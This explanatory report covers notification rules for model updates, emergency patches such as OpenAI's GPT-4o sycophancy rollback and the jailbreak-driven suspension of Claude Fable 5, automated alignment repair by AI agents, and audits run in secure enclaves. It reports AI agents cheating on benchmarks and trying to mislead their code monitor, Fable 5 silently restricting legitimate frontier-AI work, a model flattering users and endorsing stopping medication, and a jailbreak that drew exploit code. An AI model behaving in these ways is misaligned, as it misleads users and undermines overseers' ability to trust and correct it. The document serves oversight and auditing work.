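Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for deciding when to tell users. The provider chooses several measures of how the system behaves and records them at deployment as a list of numbers, m(t₀). After each update it records them again as m(tᵢ). It tells users about the update if

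Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε,

where Δ is a measure of the distance between the two lists and ε is a threshold stricter than the approved limits. In its simplest form, Δ is the sum of the absolute differences.

Suppose the ranking model finds 95 per cent of heart attacks at deployment, and ranks 20 per cent of all patients and 40 per cent of patients over 75 as urgent. The provider sets ε at 0.05. A first update changes these figures to 94, 21 and 41 per cent, so Δ is 0.03 and the provider doesn't have to tell users. A second update changes them to 94, 22 and 43 per cent. This is another change of 0.03, but the distance from the original is now 0.06, so the provider must tell users. The model still meets its minimum sensitivity of 0.90 and needs no new assessment.

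The warning has to reach people in a form they can use. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short banner on the triage screen naming the affected group, with a summary one click away and a full record for auditors. The FDA also wants developers to tell users about changes, for example through updated instructions or a version history, but a doctor in an emergency department is unlikely to read either during a shift. The hospital would acknowledge each warning, leaving evidence of who knew about the change.

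Nobody has yet shown that the rule improves decisions, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave tests of different warnings to future work. The rule also detects changes only in the measures the provider has chosen. If those measures did not include a figure for patients over 75, the second update in the example would score 0.03 and pass without a warning.

Because change is measured from a fixed starting point, once the model has moved beyond ε, every later update triggers a warning unless it moves the model back towards its original behaviour, even if it changes almost nothing. Staff might soon ignore the warnings. The provider could instead measure change from the last version that staff acknowledged, but nurses who missed that warning would then have an outdated understanding of the model. Frequent warnings also make a product look unstable, which gives the provider a commercial reason to set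 ε high. A regulator would therefore need to examine ε as closely as the pass marks.

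## Urgent fixes to general-purpose models: the GPT-4o rollback and later cases

Unlike medical device developers, chatbot developers rarely need permission to change their products, so within a day or two they can replace a model that hundreds of millions of people use. Repairs and new faults can both reach users quickly. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a useful example because the company published two accounts of what went wrong.

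### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year to May 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff often test many small adjustments to training separately, combine them into one model and evaluate that model before release.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user, and recent data. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and for this update it added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's tendency to seek people's approval above all else.

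The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One Reddit user wrote that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

The GPT-4o update had generally done well in OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an *A/B test*, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. But the safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update.

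The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the answers were good for users. The testers' unease didn't depend on those ratings, so it deserved more weight.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal monitoring had made the fault clear. Late that night OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version. This took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

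OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised better training and system prompts, more testing by users and a choice of personalities. Its longer account of 2 May added the details an auditor would most want, including the missing test and the testers' doubts.

OpenAI also changed its release process. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give some updates to volunteers first, and block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even if the only evidence was qualitative. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so it promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These changes address the causes that OpenAI identified, but outsiders can easily check only the announcements and can't see whether the company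 now listens when testers are uneasy about a model.

### Kinds of patch and who can apply them

A rollback and a new system prompt are the two shallowest of six kinds of patch. The table lists all six in order of depth and gives typical speeds for those without a named case.

| Patch | Speed | Who can apply it | What it may break | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | The developer; an operator only if the provider still offers the old version | Removes the update's improvements and restores older faults | Until the next update |
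| New system prompt | Hours | The developer; an operator can usually add instructions for its own service | Tone and answers on other subjects | Unreliable, because users can sometimes talk a model out of its instructions |
| Filter on inputs or outputs | Minutes for a simple rule, weeks for a trained classifier | The developer or the operator | Blocks harmless requests | Until someone finds a way around it |
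| Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations as it runs | Hours, once someone has found the pattern | Whoever runs the weights | Unrelated behaviour | Only while it is switched on; little public evidence from deployed products |
| Fine-tuning | Under an hour for a small model, often weeks with testing | The developer; some providers sell limited fine-tuning to operators | Other abilities and safeguards | Later training can undo it |
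| Edited or removed knowledge | Minutes to hours, before testing | Whoever holds the weights | Related facts, sometimes general ability | Often poor, especially if others can train the model further |

Steering requires particular caution as a patch because it produced false confessions in AuditBench. It can also help indirectly. In experiments by Anthropic in 2026, AI agents used steering to produce less sycophantic answers and then trained the model on those answers, so the finished model needs no steering.

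If the hospital calls its ranking model over the internet, it has few of these options. It can *pin* a version, which means calling one dated release instead of whichever one the provider currently recommends. Pinning protects the hospital from a bad update but also delays good ones, and it works only until the provider retires that version. The hospital can also add a filter, such as one that removes instructions from the complaint field, and it may be able to change its own part of the system prompt. Otherwise it can only switch the model off and have nurses rank patients.

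An operator may also not know that a developer has applied a patch. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at first restricted some work on developing frontier language models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It then made the restrictions visible and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026). Anyone comparing Fable 5 with another model on such work might have mistaken the restriction for a lack of ability. Tests for unannounced changes can help reveal such patches.

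### Edits that spread and knowledge that returns

Suppose the maximum safe dose of a drug changes. A developer could retrain its model or make a *model edit*, which alters selected weights so that the model gives the new dose. But the same weights help to produce many other answers. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues found that a single edit could make a model much worse at unrelated tasks. Testing every ability after every edit would catch this, but would remove most of the speed that makes editing attractive.

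*Unlearning* tries to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon. Deeb and Roger tested whether it does so in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They took models that had unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and then asked about the others, which the models could not have guessed from the ones used in fine-tuning. The models recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Most of the knowledge had therefore stayed in the weights, although ordinary questions no longer elicited it.

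Unlearned material can also return without further training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) examines *quantisation*, which stores weights with fewer digits so that a model needs less memory. Models that had unlearned material while keeping their general usefulness retained an average of 21 per cent of that material before quantisation and 83 per cent after quantisation to four bits per weight. Operators often quantise models to save money, so they could accidentally undo a safety patch.

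These results are for methods from 2024, and newer methods may last longer. But they are consistent with the sandbagging game, where training on one correct example restored every hidden ability. An auditor should therefore test an unlearned model again after light fine-tuning and quantisation. Unlearning offers some protection if the developer keeps the weights private and doesn't sell fine-tuning, but much less once the weights are public.

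### How to check a patch

Suppose a patient typed "put me first" in the complaint field, the ranking model put that patient first, and the hospital then added a filter. The hospital should first resubmit the original text, several times if the model's answers vary. It should also save the faulty setup so it can check that the text still causes the fault without the filter. Otherwise, something other than the filter might explain why the fault disappeared.

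The hospital then needs reworded versions of the instruction, including polite requests, other languages and text that imitates a doctor's note. Someone who hasn't seen the filter should write some of them, because the person who built it will tend to test the cases it was built for. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that training a model to do well on a single safety benchmark did not produce an improvement that generalised.

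The hospital would then run regression tests, using its invented patients again to check that the filter hasn't deleted real symptoms. That could happen when a patient writes "please see me first, I can't breathe", which contains both an instruction and a symptom.

These tests matter because a model can make more factual errors after an update meant to reduce flattery. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its answers to HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, became about 12 per cent shorter.

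| Test (out of 100) | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The standard error of the new MentalHealthBench score is about 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference is √(0.97² + 0.97²), or about 1.4 points. The score fell by 3.05 points, a little over twice that, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI published these losses and released the update despite them. A developer may reasonably accept a small loss in return for a larger gain. An operator that uses the model for health advice may disagree, but it can decide only if the developer publishes the figures.

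After the regression tests, a *staged release* gives the patch to a small group first. The size of the group determines which faults can show up. If a patch causes a serious error in one conversation in 10,000, the chance of at least one such error in n conversations is

1 − 0.9999^n.

It takes about 30,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000, and someone still has to recognise it. GPT-4o's A/B test would have contained many sycophantic answers, but OpenAI was counting how often people liked them.

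Before installing the filter, hospital staff should also practise removing it and switching to manual ranking. OpenAI still had the old version of GPT-4o but needed a day to restore it. An emergency department can't wait a day, so it needs a fallback that works without the provider.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, which the company then repaired with a filter. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, meant for general use, has strict *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block harmful ones. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

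On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model. The order took effect at once and Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The cause was a report of a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details and that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

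Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It asked eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, for the same demonstration of an exploit, and all of them could produce it. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 barely reduced the danger from this technique. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, when it had a strong interest in getting its product back. The comparison also covers only what Amazon reported, and the government may have worried about what else a bypass could allow.

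The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main repair as a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

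The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. BridgeMind, a group that runs coding benchmarks, said that after Fable 5 returned, its debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 and its score for restructuring code from 73.6 to 38.4. BridgeMind attributed the drops to requests that the classifier had passed to Opus 4.8. Nobody had independently verified these figures when IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reported them. A drop is plausible because Anthropic had predicted more false alarms, but its size may depend heavily on which tasks BridgeMind chose.

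Anthropic has since loosened its filters. In August it rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced switches to a weaker model in biology by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. In September Anthropic replaced Fable 5 as its leading general model with Fable 5.1, which is allowed to look for software weaknesses but not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says programmers can expect around 60 per cent fewer interventions from the hacking filters. In less than three months, Anthropic went from blocking the behaviour in Amazon's report to permitting much of it. How long a filter lasts therefore depends on the developer's policy as well as on attackers.

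The episode also showed how little agreement there is on which jailbreaks justify an emergency response. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. The scheme would make disputes more precise, but a government and a developer could still disagree about the scores.

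Operators couldn't protect themselves by pinning a version. A customer that had pinned Fable 5 lost it on 12 June like everyone else.

### Automated repair of ten faults

Filters do not change the underlying model. Fine-tuning can correct the behaviour itself, but researchers need time to find a method that works and to check for side effects. Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could do this research. Earlier the same year, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had presented an agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias with little human help.

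Chen and colleagues chose ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, invented facts and violations of privacy. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions, and they weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

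For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that rose from 0.40 to 0.91 would have closed 85 per cent of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. A method that closed 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks would score 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

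The agents improved all ten behaviours, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations with an auditing tool, the repaired models did better on almost every fault. These checks tested unseen variants much more thoroughly than anything OpenAI's accounts describe for GPT-4o.

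#### The comparison with human researchers

The comparison with humans is less informative. Twenty-eight safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per fault. Picking the best of 150 noisy results also makes the agents' method look better than it is.

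Anthropic's example is deception, where the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent. But the 20 per cent is an average over six researchers' proposals, while the 85 per cent is for the agents' best methods. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which is a fairer comparison and a much smaller lead. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The agents' main advantage is that they can try many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

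#### Cheating and other limits

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, they resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In others, they imitated the benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the AI monitor that approved their code. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues concede that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might succeed.

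The tests for side effects covered only three kinds of ability, so a method could have damaged others unnoticed. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the work on unlearning gives some reason to doubt that they do. Repairs can also interfere with one another. Chen and colleagues cite research in which training a model to behave more consistently entrenched its existing bad behaviours.

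In a further experiment closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the repaired version scored 65 per cent on the auditing tool's scale, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been optimising that score, so the gap between the two versions may be larger on behaviour that the tool doesn't measure.

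All this applies only to faults that somebody has already described and built a test for. OpenAI's release tests for the April update did not cover sycophancy, so an automated researcher that relied on them would have had nothing to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even if no AI system sabotages the work, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and leave everyone wrongly confident that a model is safe.

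### Who authorised the fixes and who checked them

OpenAI alone decided to release the April update, change the system prompt and roll the model back. Neither of its accounts mentions an outside check. Users could see that the flattery had stopped, but they had to trust OpenAI's explanation of what had caused it. The same is true of the update to GPT-6 Luna. The specialist site Mixed noted that OpenAI's announcement included no sample conversations or comparative results showing the reduction in flattery, so the public has better evidence of the update's side effects than of the fix.

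Fable 5 received the most outside scrutiny. The government imposed the suspension and decided when to end it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is useful evidence, but Anthropic's summary includes no method or error rate. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, but no auditor could test that standard.

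Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test September's looser filters, and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, to run automated attacks on them. Anthropic reports no jailbreak of critical severity. It didn't say in its announcement that the government had approved the change, though the government had shut the model down over similar behaviour in June. In the automated study, an AI monitor authorised each attempt, and nobody has put the repaired models into service. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the work on the open models.

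An urgent fix can't always wait for an independent test. The hospital's contract could let the developer roll back the model, change the system prompt or add a filter immediately, if the developer tells the hospital the same day and keeps a copy of the faulty version. The auditor would then have, say, ten working days to try to reproduce the original fault, test unseen variants and rerun the regression tests. Until the auditor finishes, the hospital would treat earlier findings about the affected behaviour as no longer valid. The auditor would have to test any fine-tuning or edits to the model's knowledge before release, because the hospital can't reverse these changes and their side effects are harder to predict.

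## Audits run in sealed hardware

An auditor who reruns the same tests after every patch has to keep them secret, or the developer could train the next version to pass them. But outside auditors usually reach a commercial model through the developer's servers, where the developer can read everything they send. Auditors could avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but developers rarely hand over the weights. A *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner, may let an auditor test the model without the developer seeing the tests or the auditor seeing the weights.

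### What each side has to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the *mutual privacy* problem and define it with sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the equivalents in the other direction. A mutual privacy problem exists if

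P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

The first condition clearly holds for the hospital's ranking model, because an auditor who suspects a backdoor wants to read the weights, which are the developer's most valuable secret. The second is less obvious. The developer needs to know that the auditor is staying within the agreed scope, and the easiest way to check is to watch the auditor's queries. That reveals the auditor's 5,000 invented patients, which the developer doesn't need to see.

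Knowing the test method can be as useful to a developer as knowing the questions. Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and let the emission controls underperform at all other times. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the company could not have done this so precisely without detailed knowledge of the test. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when an evaluation is happening and controls the system throughout.

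Some developers promise certain customers not to keep their queries, but it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify this. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

Auditors who keep their methods secret may find less, because developers know their models best. After METR audited one of Anthropic's early models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access would give auditors much of the same benefit, although they might have to rediscover things the developer already knows. That extra work is reasonable if the auditor wants to use a test more than once.

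### An attestable audit, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test a secret model on secret questions and publish a result that outsiders can verify. The method relies on *hashes*, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. Changing a single weight changes the model's hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. Publishing a hash therefore commits someone to a file without revealing it.

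The audit itself has six steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. A cloud computer starts an enclave from a published software image. The enclave creates a public key, which anyone can use to send it secrets, and a private key, which never leaves it.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and measurements (hashes) of the software it has loaded. This is the *attestation*. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the measurements with those of the software they expect.
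4. The developer encrypts its weights so that only this enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with its code and questions.
5. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops either side's code from tampering with the record. Only one overall result comes out.
6. The enclave hashes the model and the test. The chip signs the two hashes, the enclave publishes them with the result in a public log, and the enclave shuts down.

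Schnabl and colleagues then use the record to protect the model's users. When the hospital wants to rank a patient, a new enclave loads the model and compares its hash with the audited model's hash. If the hashes differ, the enclave stops. Otherwise, it returns the ranking with a signed record that links the model, the patient's details, the ranking and the audit result. This would prevent a developer from showing the auditor a careful version and giving the hospital a worse one. After a missed heart attack, the hospital could also prove which version had ranked the patient, even if the developer had since replaced it.

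### What an outsider can check

Suppose the log contains the following invented record, with the hashes shortened.

| Entry | Value | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave software | 5d20… | Rebuild the software from its published source and compare the hash |
| Model | a41f… | Compare it with the hash attached to today's rankings |
| Test code and patients | 7c09… | See whether two audits used the same test |
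| Result | 1.8 per cent of heart attack cases outside the top tenth of the queue | Confirm that the record links this figure to the hashes above |
| Signature | From the chip | Check it with the chip maker's public key |

If the hospital's rankings carry the model hash b93e… in December, anyone, including a journalist with no access to the model, can see that the audit doesn't cover that model because the validity condition about the model version has failed. But the hash doesn't show how much the model changed, since changing one weight and replacing the whole model both produce a different hash. It also doesn't cover the hospital's intake form or filters unless they run inside the enclave too.

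Once the auditor stops using the invented patients, it can publish them. Anyone can then hash them, confirm that the hash matches 7c09… and judge whether the test was fair.

The log may be incomplete, because whoever controls the cloud computer can cut its connection before a bad result is published. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only block the service from their threat model. But the enclave also publishes an attestation when it starts, so an audit that starts but never produces a result is suspicious.

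### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to GPUs, the chips that normally run language models. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, quantised to four bits per weight so that it would fit. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarisation) and ToxicChat (users' messages, including some jailbreaks).

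| Measure | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, model not quantised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy (per cent) | 51.4 | 52.6 | 58.9 |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference (maximum 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers (per cent) | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put this at 21.7 times, but that figure matches the comparison between the GPU and an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost therefore came from not using a GPU, and the enclave itself multiplied the cost by 2.2. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable GPUs to have an overhead of about five times.

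Quantisation is a more serious problem for an auditor than the price. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the original did on the GPU. The toxicity rates differ by only one answer in 500, so that comparison is too imprecise to show whether compression affects safety. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave sign a record that the compressed model came from the original, and argue that developers can then present an audit of one as a valid approximation for the other. But quantisation can bring back dangerous material that a model had unlearned, so someone still has to test whether the compressed model behaves like the original.

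### Two pilots with real organisations

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried a similar audit in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of AISI's questions. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files and computing the answer took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what would run.

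Neither side had risked a real secret until a pilot that Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights of Google's model and that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could not see the model's responses either.

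AVERI first tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks. The prompts, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), explains how the two sides handled each other's code. A developer may want to hide parts of the program that runs its model, but an evaluator can't safely let unknown code near its questions. Each side can therefore black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator doesn't learn what the hidden code does, but it knows that the code can't leak the questions.

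Google did not fully meet this condition. Its program contained proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody outside the company could inspect all the code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its source, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

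Trask and colleagues write that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against them. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer from which AVERI was trying to hide its questions. AVERI was better protected than if it had sent Google the prompts in the ordinary way, but it still had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" implies.

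The technical report gives no scores, so the public can't tell from it how safe the model is. The pilot's achievement was getting a large developer's lawyers and security staff to agree to put a commercial model into an enclave with another party's questions. NIST, the US standards agency, also plans to run evaluations with OpenMined's software and use what it learns to develop voluntary standards.

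### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets anyone check that an answer came from a particular set of weights, without seeing the weights or trusting a chip or its maker. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, much like a hash. When the model answers a question, the developer's computer also produces a proof that those weights gave that answer. The developer could cheat only by breaking the cryptography.

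In a zero-knowledge audit, the developer still sees the auditor's questions, because its computer must process them to produce the proof. Bucknall and colleagues criticise two earlier proposals for this. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore solve only half of the mutual privacy problem. A developer could run the proving software in an enclave to hide the questions, but the auditor would then have to trust the chip again.

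The time needed to produce a proof was long the main obstacle. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that on an ordinary processor, a proof for GPT-2 with a context of just 16 tokens took 104 seconds for the small version and 526 seconds for the large one. Newer systems use GPUs and handle much larger models.

| System | Model | Speed | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds for one run of the model | 183 kB | Yes |
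| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve, from Anthropic | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the figures for the other two come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026). Solberg built Sable, so his account of FlashProve describes a competitor. Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, so its inference is much easier to prove than its total size suggests.

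A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. An audit with 1,000 questions of that length would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost $64, which most auditors could afford. But each proof reveals a little about the computation, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model's weights. Solberg recommends Sable for open models.

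FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it proves only one output token, the most probable one. That would be enough if the hospital's model answered "urgent" or "routine" with a single token. For longer answers, FlashProve offers an optional check with a looser criterion.

These proofs also require exact arithmetic. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly between machines. Sable therefore converts the model to whole numbers. The converted Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions. Two newer models lost at most 1.7 points on tests of knowledge and mathematics after conversion. The proof covers only the converted model, so it does not verify what customers receive if the developer serves them the original.

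*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also describes a much faster method. The developer takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run of the model, then reveals the values and weights along one path through the network for someone to check. This is fast enough for everyday use, but it exposes those weights and probably gives less assurance than a proof of the whole computation.

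### SFAIR: repeated tests by a regulator

An enclave or a proof makes a single test more trustworthy, but a regulator also needs to repeat the test without warning. *Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Elahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes SFAIR, a framework designed for this. The developer submits its system before release. The regulator tests it, keeps a copy of the approved version, and then installs a monitor on the computer that hosts the deployed system to watch for changes to its files and software.

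At random times, SFAIR sends randomly chosen test inputs to both the deployed system and the preserved copy. It counts the inputs that only one of them handles correctly. This can reveal changes that an average would hide. Suppose the approved ranking model handles 80 of 100 invented patients correctly. An altered version also handles 80 correctly, but it fails on ten that the original got right and succeeds on ten that the original got wrong. The average is the same, but SFAIR counts 20 differences.

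Elahi and colleagues tried SFAIR on an open-source system that detects faces and classifies their gender. They tested its accuracy, fairness, speed and resistance to small changes in the images. In 500 rounds, the unaltered system matched its copy. After they retrained it, its average score rose to 90.1, compared with 79.7 for the copy, and SFAIR detected the change. The retraining added images from the dataset that SFAIR uses for its tests, so part of the improvement may have come from training on test material. Running SFAIR's own software in enclaves slowed each test by less than 1 per cent on average.

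SFAIR protects the regulator's questions poorly. It removes revealing file names from the images, but the deployed system runs outside the enclaves, so its developer can save every image that arrives. Each round uses 100 of the 500 images available for a property. After ten rounds, the developer would have seen

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89,

or 89 per cent of them. Elahi and colleagues calculate that a developer has almost no chance of guessing a test's exact inputs in advance. But it could wait until a familiar image arrives and pass it to the approved version. The regulator would have to keep adding new images or require the deployed system to run in an enclave as well.

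Large language models are harder still to check, because the regulator needs expensive hardware to run its own copy. Elahi and colleagues suggest comparing such a model with its recorded earlier scores, but concede that this is more vulnerable to guessing and to replayed answers. A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, so the regulator would need statistical tests to tell from its outputs whether it had changed.

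### Trust in the chip

An enclave's guarantees depend on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. Anyone who obtained them could sign false attestations. The manufacturer's lowest layer of software is also closed, so users have to trust it too. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable, because every customer gets the same layer and a cloud provider can't alter it to target a particular customer.

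Researchers have broken enclaves before. Schnabl and colleagues cite BadRAM, an attack presented in May 2025 that uses *memory aliasing*, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. An attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the chip's defences do not cover. They also cite attacks that read secrets from side effects of a computation or send the enclave malicious interrupts. SFAIR is not designed to stop attacks that use side effects or sophisticated physical attacks. That is a large exception, because whoever hosts the machine can open it up, and in Google's pilot the developer was the host.

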